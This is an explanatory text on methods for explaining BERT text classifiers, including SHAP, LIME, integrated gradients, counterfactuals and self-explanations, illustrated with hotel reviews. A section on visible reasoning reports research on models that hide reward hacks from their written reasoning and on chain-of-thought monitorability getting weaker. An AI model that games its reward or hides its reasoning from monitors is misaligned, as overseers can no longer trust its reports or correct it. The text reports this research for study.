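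This theorem is the main argument for SHAP over its rivals, but it assumes we know what the classifier returns when some words are missing. BERT has no built-in way to read a sentence with gaps, so someone has to decide what to put in them. Each choice leads to a different set of Shapley values, and every set satisfies the theorem.

Exact calculation is also impractical for most real texts, because the formula requires the model's output for every subset of the words. Two words have four subsets, 20 have about a million, and 30 have about a billion. A computer that classified 1,000 texts per second would need about 12 days to explain one 30-word review and almost 35 years for a 40-word one. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

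SHAP software therefore estimates the values from a sample. One approach averages each word's contributions over random orderings. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orderings. In our phrase, each ordering gives "bad" either −2 or +1.2. With ten random orderings, the average comes out positive about 17% of the time, although the true value is −0.4. With 100 orderings, this happens less than 1% of the time. A two-word phrase doesn't need sampling, but the same error can occur in a long review for any word whose effect depends on its neighbours. The word's colour may change from red to green when an analyst runs the explanation again.

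### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the classifier with a weighted word list that is meant to hold only for texts close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The software creates many copies of the review with random words removed and runs the classifier on each. It gives each copy *z* a weight according to its similarity to the original,

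*π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*² / *σ*²)

where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and *σ* sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. It then looks for the linear model *g* that makes the weighted squared error as small as possible:

Σ *π*(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

The user limits how many words get a score, often to around ten. The explanation is the weights of those words in *g*.

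Suppose for the moment that all four versions of our phrase have equal weight. The best linear fit is then

*g* = −0.8 + 1.4*n* − 0.4*b*

The slopes are the same as the Shapley values, so the coloured text would look identical. But the fitted model predicts 0.2 for "not bad", where the classifier gives 1. It misses the other three versions by 0.8 as well, because a linear model has no term for the combined effect of the two words. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can estimate how well the linear model fits and report this to the user. Without that figure, a manager can't tell a good fit from a poor one. (The slopes match only because there are two words. With three or more, an equal-weight fit generally differs from Shapley too.)

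In practice LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. If the full phrase has a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.2, the slopes become +2.04 for "not" and +0.24 for "bad", so "bad" is now a positive word. As the weights of the more distant copies shrink further, the scores approach those from deletion. Changing the width *σ* alone can therefore change whether "bad" appears in red or green, and most readers of the explanation never see this setting.

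Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are a matter of convention. They derived weights with which the same kind of regression gives exact Shapley values:

*π*(*z*) = (*d* − 1) / [ *C*(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*) ]

where *k* is the number of words left in the copy and *C*(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words out of *d*. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, which forces the linear model to match the classifier on both. In a 30-word review, a copy with one word missing weighs about 40 million times as much as a copy with half its words missing. This version, Kernel SHAP, also has to rely on a sample of copies when the text is long. In their earlier paper *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee had already found that LIME's usual weights lead to a markedly different division of combined effects.

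*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random copies are another source of variation, because a new sample can produce a new explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies per text in their experiments with product reviews. A small classifier can process that many quickly, but BERT takes far longer, and Bastings and colleagues used between 100 and 3,000.

Even an approximate explanation can help a developer by showing where to look for problems. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. Among the highest-scoring words in one post were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. A simple count in the training data, which required no assumptions about missing words, confirmed the problem. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the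 texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Gradients

Deletion, SHAP and LIME need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work with a model that a firm rents from a supplier. If the firm has the model, it can also use gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small changes in the input. One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, computes the gradients for all tokens.

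The input numbers in BERT are the token vectors, so each token gets 768 gradients, and the software has to condense these into one score. It can take their average, or their overall length (the square root of the sum of their squares). Or it can multiply each gradient by the corresponding number in the token's vector and add up the products, which is called gradient-times-input:

score(*i*) = ∇ᵢ*f* · *x*ᵢ

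For a token whose vector has only two numbers, 2 and 1, with gradients of 0.6 and −0.8, the average gradient is −0.1, the length of the gradient vector is 1.0, and gradient-times-input gives +0.4. Bastings and colleagues found all three ways of scoring a token in published work. The length can never be negative, so it shows how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token raises or lowers it.

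To apply gradients to "not bad", we can let *n* and *b* in the formula take any value from 0 to 1. When both are 1, the slope is −0.2 + 3.2 = 3 for "not" and −2 + 3.2 = 1.2 for "bad". These slopes equal the deletion scores because the formula changes at a constant rate when only one variable changes. BERT's output does not change at a constant rate, so the two methods usually give different scores for BERT.

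They differ most where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient-times-input gives *x* no credit, even though *x* is the only input and raised the output from 0 to 1. A classifier's output may level off in the same way on a review with ten insults. Making any one insult slightly stronger or weaker then changes nothing, so all ten can get scores near zero.

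### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, is to average the gradients along the way from a baseline *x*′, which stands for an "empty" input, to the actual text *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) d*α*

As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the text. In the levelled-off example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives *x* the full credit of 1.

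In our phrase, both dials now turn up together. The slope for "bad" is −2 + 3.2*α*, so it rises from −2 to +1.2, crosses zero when the dials are at 0.625, and averages −0.4. The slope for "not" averages +1.4. These scores add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline.

These scores again equal the Shapley values, but the match is particular to this simple formula. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a case where the two methods differ, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, because a small change in the second never affects the output. Shapley values assign half to each, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues consider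 the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. If it uses only one step, at the end of the line, "bad" scores +1.2, the same as with gradient-times-input. Ten steps give −0.24 and 100 give −0.38. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps, though a translation model took up to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum of the scores, which should be 1 in our example. After ten steps it is 1.32, so the analyst needs more steps. This check makes a poor approximation easier to spot than with LIME.

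With text, the vector halfway between the baseline and "bad" does not correspond to any word, and BERT was not trained on such inputs. The gradients there may be weak evidence of how the model treats real sentences.

### Relevance propagation and newer methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network. It takes the output, +1 for our phrase, as an amount of "relevance" and divides it among the units in the layer below, then divides their amounts among the layer below that, until it reaches the tokens. The basic rule is

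*R*ᵢ = Σ over *j* of (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

where *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributes to the input of unit *j* above it. Each unit thus receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, and the total stays the same from layer to layer.

If a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of +3 and −2 from two units below it, those units get relevance scores of +3 and −2. But if the contributions are +3 and −2.9, the rule divides by their sum, 0.1, and the scores become +30 and −29. A common variant adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the scores are smaller, at +15 and −14.5, but they add up to only 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. Attention layers need further rules because they multiply weights by value vectors. Chefer and colleagues published a version for transformers in 2021.

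Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that return the same output for every possible input. This objection matters to a customer, who is affected only by the output. But an engineer who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output may see it as an advantage that the scores depend on the network's internal structure.

In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) show that an existing method, which multiplies gradients by BERT's internal vectors, overlooks the word "slow" in the negative review "It is very slow". Their method first subtracts the internal vectors of reference texts from those of the input text, using references that the model considers very unlikely to belong to the predicted class. It uses 30 stored references per class and averages the more successful results.

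*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network to predict, from BERT's attention weights, which words a person would mark as reasons for the label. "Counted" therefore means something different here than in all the methods above. A word that people would mark gets a high score even if removing it hardly changes the output. This may suit a reader who wants a quick summary, but not one who wants to know which words affected the output.

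### Settings that users rarely see

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) is a free software library for BERT and newer language models, so a firm does not have to program attribution methods itself. It offers ten of them, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, deletion and integrated gradients. With a few lines of code, a user can produce a sentence whose words are coloured by their scores, usually within seconds. Like all such software, the library comes with several choices already made for the user.

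To build a baseline, software can replace a missing word with BERT's mask token, its token for unknown words or a vector of zeros, or it can close the gap. None of these is neutral. Bastings and colleagues note that fine-tuning does not use the mask token, so the classifier never learns how to treat it in a review. Closing the gap changes the position of every later word. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the zero vector is not a valid text input, but defend it by arguing that unimportant words tend to end up with small vectors.

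If the classifier returns +0.6 for two mask tokens and the other three outputs stay the same, the Shapley values change to +1.1 for "not" and −0.7 for "bad". They add up to 0.4, the difference between the output for "not bad" and the new baseline of +0.6. If an analyst compares "not bad" with "not" instead of an empty text, "bad" scores +1.2 and "not" scores zero, because only "bad" differs between the two texts.

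A more realistic option is to fill the gap with words that would fit. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values similarly, as averages over what the missing parts could be, given the words that remain, but they use simpler approximations in practice. "The room was not …" might continue with "clean" or "ready", and reviews with such sentences are mostly complaints. If the log-odds for these completed sentences average −1.5, replacing "bad" lowers the output from +1 to −1.5, which gives the word a score of +2.5, compared with +1.2 by deletion. This approach avoids broken sentences, but the explanation depends on a second model that proposes the words.

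**Probability or log-odds.** In our phrase, the Shapley values for the probability are +0.28 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". The value for "not" is more than five times the size of the value for "bad", compared with three and a half times on the log-odds scale. The two scales differ more when the classifier is confident, because a change in log-odds then barely changes the probability.

LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, fits a linear model to probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that this model can predict values below 0 or above 1. Using log-odds avoids this, but the scores no longer describe changes in the probability the user sees.

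Interpreto's default target is instead the separate sum that the classifier computes for each class before comparing them. A word that raises the sums for "positive" and "negative" by 0.5 each would get a score of +0.5, even though it doesn't change the probability. For a two-class sentiment model, the difference between the sums is usually a better target.

Poché and colleagues say that an explanation typically takes between 10 and 100 runs of the model. For a 30-word review, 100 runs cover about one in ten million of the possible subsets of its words. That may be enough if the words affect the prediction mostly independently, but a user can find out only by repeating the calculation with a different or larger random sample.

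**Words or tokens.** If the software splits "uncomfy" into "un" and "comfy", the two pieces behave like "not" and "bad" with the signs reversed, and the display may show half of the word in green. Interpreto scores whole words by default because pieces are hard to interpret. Adding up the pieces' scores does not always give the same result as removing the whole word, since other words in the sentence may interact with both pieces.

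The same applies to phrases. If the software treats "not bad" as one unit, the unit scores +1 by both deletion and Shapley, and the disagreement over "bad" disappears. But someone must decide which words to group. In *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability*, Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong (2025) used a grammar program to find phrases and replaced them with padding tokens. In a favourable film review, "a fresh, quirky charm" scored negative in an analysis of BERT's embedding layer and positive in one of its encoder layers. They suggest that the embedding layer links such words to criticism, but the padding tokens could also have produced the negative score.

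Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attribution scores. It covers all of these settings, the random seed, and whether the display drops the scores' signs. They also advise analysts to match the settings before concluding that two methods disagree about a model. A firm that buys an explanation tool can ask the supplier for the same information, because its staff cannot interpret a word highlighted in red without knowing what the scores are measured against.

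### From single scores to "top drivers" charts

Few managers look at coloured sentences one by one. Feedback dashboards often have a bar chart of the "top drivers of sentiment" instead, perhaps with "staff" and "location" on the positive side and "noise" and "queue" on the negative. One way to make such a chart is to compute attribution scores for thousands of reviews and combine each word's scores into one number.

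Ribeiro and colleagues give an early formula for this. The importance of word *j* is

*I*ⱼ = √( Σ over reviews *i* of |*W*ᵢⱼ| )

where *W*ᵢⱼ is the word's LIME score in review *i*. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the result shows how much a word mattered but not in which direction. Other charts keep the sign and take an average. If "breakfast" scores +0.8 in 50 reviews and −0.8 in another 50, its signed average is zero and it drops off the chart. The unsigned average is 0.8, which may put it at the top. Neither version tells the manager that guests are split over breakfast, perhaps because one hotel serves a good one and another does not.

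Adding and averaging also produce different rankings. Suppose "room" scores either +0.1 or −0.1 in each of 2,000 reviews, and "bedbugs" scores −3 in each of 20 reviews. Ignoring sign, the scores add up to 200 for "room" and 60 for "bedbugs", so "room" ranks first by total. "Bedbugs" ranks first by average, with a score 30 times as large. A manager planning next year's renovation may want the totals, but one deciding what to fix today should see the averages.

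The choice of attribution method also affects the chart. Suppose "bad" appears in ten reviews, five that say only "bad" and five that say "not bad". Both methods score it −2 in the first five. In the other five, it scores −0.4 by Shapley and +1.2 by deletion. The bar for "bad", which shows its average score, is therefore −1.2 in a Shapley chart and −0.4 in a deletion chart, even though the classifier and reviews are the same. The chart is even less reliable for words like "not", because their effect depends almost entirely on what follows.

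One advantage of Shapley values and integrated gradients over deletion scores is that they can divide a change in the average output among words. For each review, they add up to the output minus the baseline, so they also add up over a month of reviews. If the average log-odds fell by 0.3 between February and March, and the average contribution of "queue" per review went from −0.05 to −0.25, then "queue" accounts for 0.2 of the fall.

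This partly answers the colleague who asked why satisfaction fell in March, but two different events could have caused the change. The share of guests who mention queues may have risen from 5% to 25%, while each mention still scored −1. Or the share may have stayed at 5% while the score per mention went from −1 to −5, because those guests wrote about queues much more angrily. The hotel would need more front-desk staff in the first case, and would need to find out what happened to a few guests in the second.

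Also, the breakdown applies to the average log-odds, but most firms report the share of positive reviews. If one review's log-odds fall from +5 to +3, the average drops much more than if they fall from +0.1 to −0.1, but only the second fall changes the share. An exact breakdown of the average may therefore be a poor guide to the share.

The word "driver" implies more than any of these numbers can support. Attribution describes what moved the classifier's output, and Sarpong and Commey warn against treating it as a measure of what matters outside the model. If "breakfast" has a long negative bar, better breakfasts might raise satisfaction, or guests already annoyed about something else may tend to list every flaw, including breakfast. The hotel chain could find out by improving breakfast at some hotels and comparing their later reviews with those of the rest.

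Ribeiro and colleagues used their formula to choose a small set of texts that together covered the most important words, and then showed people those texts with their explanations. They did not intend the formula to replace reading individual cases. A dashboard can also show individual cases by letting the manager click a word's bar and read a few of the reviews behind it, including some where the word's score has the opposite sign.

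## Counterfactuals, training examples and written reasons

Word scores divide the credit for a prediction among the words of a text. A hotel guest whose message waited in the ordinary queue may find it more useful to know what wording would have sent it to an experienced agent. A counterfactual explanation shows this with a slightly changed text that the classifier labels differently. Other methods look for the training texts that shaped a prediction, or have a language model write out a reason. A firm can check some of these explanations much more easily than others.

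### The smallest edit that changes the label

For a text *x*, a counterfactual search looks for the text *x*′ that

minimises *D*(*x*, *x*′), provided that label(*x*′) ≠ label(*x*)

where *D* is the distance between the two texts. The simplest distance is the number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace. "The room was not bad" has log-odds of +1, and an edit has to bring them below zero. Four edits that do so, with illustrative scores, are:

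| Edited review | Edit | Log-odds | Probability of positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room was bad. | "not" deleted | −2 | 0.12 |
| The room was not. | "bad" deleted | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| The room was not clean. | "bad" replaced | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| The room was very bad. | "not" replaced | −3 | 0.05 |

All four edits are minimal because each changes a single word, but they suggest different explanations. The first suggests that the review was classified as positive because of "not". The third suggests that it was because of "bad", which few managers would expect. Both explanations are correct, because many different edits to this review would change its classification. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

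Breaking the tie requires another rule. Checking for fluency would rule out "The room was not", and favoring clear-cut results would lead to "very bad". Whoever sets up the software chooses this rule, just as they choose the baseline for an attribution method.

The label may also be the wrong thing to change, because the guest is asking about the queue, where the threshold is 0.30 rather than 0.50. With a score of 0.45, "The room was not" would get a negative label but still wait with the rest. To explain the routing, the firm has to search for an edit that crosses the 0.30 threshold.

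Counterfactuals are more informative than single-word deletion when words repeat each other's meaning. In the review with "dirty" and "filthy", deleting either word barely moved the log-odds. A counterfactual search that starts with deletions has to continue until it has changed both words, and the result shows the manager that the two words together kept the review classified as negative.

Finding the smallest edit can take a lot of computation. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 150,000 ways to replace one word in a five-word review and about 9 billion ways to replace two. At 1,000 texts per second, the first search takes two and a half minutes and the second takes more than three months. Practical systems therefore try only a small selection of edits and may miss the smallest one.

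In *Hybrid Approach to Explain BERT Model*, Hedhili and Bouallagui built such a system for a BERT classifier they had fine-tuned on 20,000 IMDB reviews. The classifier labelled 88% of another 5,000 reviews correctly. The system masks the three most important tokens in a text, and BERT, which learned to fill in masked tokens during pretraining, proposes eight replacements for each. The system then runs the classifier on all 512 combinations and keeps those that get the opposite label.

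One of their examples described a horror film that tried to include emotional depth but ended up "reducing" the fears and leaving the audience "disconnected". One edit that changed the label had the film "increasing" the fears and leaving the audience "grounded". Another contained the ungrammatical phrase "greater the fears". The filter checks only the label, so the candidates it keeps may include larger edits than necessary.

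To help users choose among counterfactuals, Hedhili and Bouallagui add a diagram of expert knowledge about films, which links horror scenes to fear and emotional depth, and recommend the counterfactuals that fit it. This makes the explanations seem more sensible, but it could also hide a fault in the classifier. If the classifier had learned to associate an actor's name with bad films, a counterfactual that exposed this would not fit the diagram, and a user might discard it. The study reports no measurements of how often the search for counterfactuals succeeds or how well people understand the results.

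A firm can also choose an edit to test a particular suspicion. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, describe an Amazon hiring system that treated "chess club membership" as a positive signal and "Women's chess club membership" as a negative one. A hotel chain could similarly change only the nationality mentioned in a complaint and see whether the model sends the complaint to a different queue.

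The EU's highest court has mentioned explanations of this general kind, and they are practical for anyone who handles complaints because an agent can run the edited text and confirm the result in seconds. However, the agent learns only about the wording. A message saying "The room was bad" would have reached an experienced agent sooner, but the guest did not think the room was bad. The guest learns only how to word a message for the software, whereas a loan applicant who learns that a smaller debt would have changed the outcome can pay some of it off.

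### Training examples behind a prediction

Counterfactuals and word scores take the trained classifier as given. An engineer who finds a strange prediction may want to know which training texts led to it. Influence functions estimate how much the loss on one review would change if the firm removed a single text from the training data and trained again:

change in loss ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(review)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(training text)

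Here *n* is the number of training texts, and each *g* is the gradient of the loss on that text with respect to the model's parameters. The matrix *H* describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change. The loss on the review treats the predicted label as correct. If a model has one parameter and 1,000 training texts, the gradients are 2 and 3, and the curvature is 6, the change is 2 × 3 / 6 / 1,000 = 0.001. The loss would rise without that training text, so the text supported the prediction. A negative result would mean the text worked against it. For all of BERT's 110 million parameters, *H* would have about 12 quadrillion entries, so software has to approximate it.

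Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov tested this on BERT in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020). They compared influential training examples with highlighted words on sentiment analysis and natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The training examples were particularly useful for inference, because the answer depends on how the two sentences relate, which highlighted words may not show. They also used influence to look for misleading patterns in the training data, such as a link between the label "follows" and sentence pairs that share many words.

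Suppose our classifier starts labeling "not bad" as negative. Attribution may show that "bad" lowered the score, which the manager could have guessed. The most influential training texts may be 40 reviews that begin with "not bad" and then complain about the bill. The firm can then add other reviews that contain the phrase and fine-tune the model again.

The firm should treat the list as a set of leads, because the formula assumes that training reached the minimum of a convex loss, which is at best roughly true of a deep network. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so the engineer can remove the suspected texts, retrain, and see whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, the cause may lie in pretraining, which a search of the firm's own labelled texts does not cover.

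Software can also look up training reviews that resemble the new one. Hedhili and Bouallagui describe a system that retrieves cases in which similar words had similar importance. Such cases are easier to find and may help an agent see how annotators labelled comparable texts, but they may not have affected the prediction. The firm can send customers little from either method, because the examples may be other customers' private messages.

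### Extracted passages

A passage from the complaint is easier to share, but how much it explains depends on how the software uses it. In one design, one network selects a passage and a second assigns the label from that passage alone. If the passage is "I have now called four times" and the label is negative, the firm knows that the second network did not receive the rest of the complaint.

However, the first network read the whole text, and the firm does not know why it selected that sentence. When developers train the two networks together, the selection can also become a code for the label. The first network might select a comma from every negative complaint and a full stop from every positive one. The second would then get the labels right from punctuation alone, and the extracts would be useless as reasons. Developers can make this less likely by requiring longer passages and by checking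 whether a person can guess the label from the extract.

A user can also ask a generative model to quote the passage that decided its label, but the label need not depend on the quotation. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) tested three fairly small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on two classification tasks. The passages the models extracted agreed closely with human judgement, but did not always fully and accurately explain what determined the label. A manager who finds such a quotation convincing has learned a good reason for the label, but a person could have found that reason without the model.

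### Asking a model to explain its own label

A generative model can also explain a label in its own words. Each token can depend only on those before it, so a reason written after the label cannot have influenced the label. A reason written first can influence it, but the model still has access to the whole review and may use parts that the reason does not mention.

If BERT produced the score, a reason written by another model is even less directly connected to the calculation. A service manager could paste the hotel review and its score of 0.73 into a chatbot and ask for an explanation. The chatbot has no access to BERT's parameters, so it can only suggest why a review like this might get that score.

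*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of ChatGPT on 100 film-review sentences. The model had to label each sentence as positive or negative and score every word from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), either before or after giving the label. It labelled 92% of the sentences correctly without explaining, 88% when it gave the label first, and 85% when it scored the words first. With only 100 sentences, these differences could be due to chance. But a request for an explanation is part of the model's input and could change its answers, so a firm that adds such a request to its prompt should measure accuracy again.

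Some of ChatGPT's word scores do not fit the labels. In one sentence, a film's star spending the whole film in a coma is "never a good sign". ChatGPT gave "good" +0.8, "never" −0.5 and "coma" −0.7, and then correctly labelled the sentence negative, although the scores for all its words add up to +2.3. In another sentence, which was praise for the portrait of a "conflicted" soldier, ChatGPT scored that word −0.5 when it gave the scores first and +0.8 when it gave the label first.

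Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores with those from LIME and single-word deletion by removing the words each method ranked highest and recording how far ChatGPT's output fell. When ChatGPT gave its scores first, the output fell by 0.19 for its own ranking, 0.17 for LIME's and 0.15 for deletion's. ChatGPT's explanations therefore did about as well as the others and took far less computation, since LIME needed 183 runs and about 20 minutes for an average sentence. But the three methods disagreed considerably about which words mattered.

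This result could mean that all three methods were mediocre or that the test could not distinguish them. Removing the top-ranked word changed the label in only 7% to 18% of sentences, whichever method ranked the words. ChatGPT also favoured round numbers such as 0.5. When it gave the scores first, it used fewer than three different scores per sentence on average, although the average sentence had 18 words. Huang and colleagues think ChatGPT was imitating how a person would rate words, and a person would not measure each word's effect to three decimal places.

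Madsen and colleagues avoided numerical scores. They asked open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families for explanations in three forms, then checked each one by running the model again:

- For a counterfactual, the model edited the review to reverse its sentiment, and the new version had to get the opposite label.
- For a word list, the model named the words it needed, and the review had to become unclassifiable without them.
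- For a redaction, the model blanked out the important words itself, and again had to be unable to classify what remained.

The second run used a new session, because in the same conversation the model might give the expected label just to follow the earlier request. On IMDB reviews, the explanations that passed most often were counterfactuals for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's counterfactuals failed on the other three tasks. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general, and have no reason to trust free-form ones that nobody can check this way.

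An explanation can pass the check without being useful. A model would pass the counterfactual test by replacing an entire review with "Great film!" and the redaction test by blanking out every word, although Madsen and colleagues did not see the latter happen. Other researchers object that such checks measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it reports what the model computed. This objection is serious for the word lists but matters less for a counterfactual, because "this edit changes the label" is a claim about outputs, and the second run confirms or refutes it.

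Later work supports this use of counterfactuals. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* found that counterfactuals can be highly faithful and close to the original text, but that users have to check each one. Madsen and colleagues also suggested training models to explain themselves more faithfully. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) follows this suggestion, using the same three forms of explanation and mainly the same kind of check.

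### Visible reasoning in 2026

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a firm may be able to store these steps with the result. They seem more promising than a reason written afterwards, because the model can use them to reach its answer. To test whether the steps are complete, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the hint changes the model's answer but the steps don't mention it, the steps are incomplete. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examines such omissions.

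Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalised a model for reward hacks it discussed in its written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

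*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

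OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that written reasoning may become less informative even without such accidents. Models that are better at predicting text can do more without writing down steps, and some kinds of training make models better able to control what the steps contain. OpenAI calls these imperfect indicators, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

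These findings mostly concern advanced models on difficult tasks, and the same percentages may not apply to hotel reviews. But a short review is easy enough for a model to classify without written steps, so any steps it does write may have had little effect on the label.

When a manager files the model's explanation as the reason for a decision, that explanation may be plausible without being what led the model to the decision. Suppose the model leaves a message in the ordinary queue and explains, "The guest is satisfied and does not ask for a refund." An agent can check whether both statements are true by reading the message. To check whether the missing refund request affected the routing, the agent has to add one and run the model again in a new session, preferably with several wordings. If the message stays in the ordinary queue each time, the file should not give the missing request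 as the reason. If it moves, the manager can record that a refund request would have changed the routing, along with the texts and model version used in the test.

The firm should also be careful about training a model to give more acceptable reasons. If explanations keep mentioning a guest's poor English, penalising those explanations could remove the mentions without changing how poor English affects the routing. The firm can test for this by submitting the same complaints in fluent and broken English and comparing where the model sends them.

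## Faithfulness and stability: whether an explanation reports what the model did

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model computed, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. An agent who reads a complaint about a dirty room and sees "dirty" highlighted will probably find the highlight plausible because they know what complaints usually mean, but they have no independent knowledge of what the classifier did with this one.

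Suppose the complaint reads "The bathroom was dirty and nobody answered the phone. 3 out of 10." Bastings and colleagues cite two studies in which BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews learned to largely ignore the text of a review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10" or "7 / 10". This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to learn. If the hotel's classifier has learned the same shortcut, an explanation that highlights "dirty" and "nobody" is convincing but false, because the classifier relied mainly on the rating. The firm may find out only when a guest writes "Last year I gave this place 3 out of 10, but now it's wonderful" and the classifier treats the message as a complaint.

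Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should not judge an explanation's faithfulness by people's opinion of it. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors because highlighted punctuation looks suspicious, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the classifier reached its label. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to scoring explanations against words that annotators marked as important, since annotators mark what a model should use. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

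An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the model's calculation, so researchers can always find some text on which an explanation method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose assessing how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of text. A method that works well on film reviews may mislead a firm that applies it to insurance complaints.

### Erasure tests

Nobody has a list of BERT's true reasons to compare an explanation with, so researchers test what should follow if the explanation were right. If the highlighted words mattered, removing them should change the output. If they were all that mattered, the output should stay the same when only they remain. The two standard measures are

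comprehensiveness = *p*(whole text) − *p*(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *p*(whole text) − *p*(highlighted words alone)

where *p* is the probability of the label. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, a sufficiency score near zero.

If we assume that "The room was" has no effect by itself, the illustrative probabilities from earlier sections give the following results for "The room was not bad".

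| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61 | 0.73 − 0.45 = 0.28 |
| bad | 0.73 − 0.45 = 0.28 | 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61 |
| not, bad | 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23 | 0.73 − 0.73 = 0 |

"Not" is the best explanation by the first measure and "not bad" is the best by the second, even though we know exactly how this toy classifier treats the two words. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests rely on the assumption that different parts of a text contribute independently. That assumption fails here because the effects of "not" and "bad" depend on each other.

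Sufficiency can even be negative. In an example from Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone get a higher probability of being positive than the whole film-review sentence they come from. The researchers used BERT and three other models to compute sufficiency for passages that human annotators had marked. A good score did not predict that a model would classify better when trained to attend to those passages. They concluded that sufficiency captures the influence of the words that were removed and reveals little in absolute terms about the words that remain.

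A more general objection is that erasing words produces text unlike anything in the model's training data. When the probability drops after an erasure, the removed words may have mattered, or the classifier may be reacting to a broken sentence. It helps to compare each method with random erasure of the same number of words, because both texts are then equally incomplete.

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) replaced tokens with BERT's symbol for unknown words, starting with those an explanation method ranked most important, until the predicted label changed. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, this took 22% of the tokens with SHAP's ranking, 38% with integrated gradients and 61% in random order. On IMDB, also film reviews, it took 10% with SHAP and 58% in random order. On financial news headlines, it took 60% with SHAP and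 72% in random order, so a credit officer has much less reason to trust SHAP's highlights on such headlines than a reader of film reviews has to trust them on reviews.

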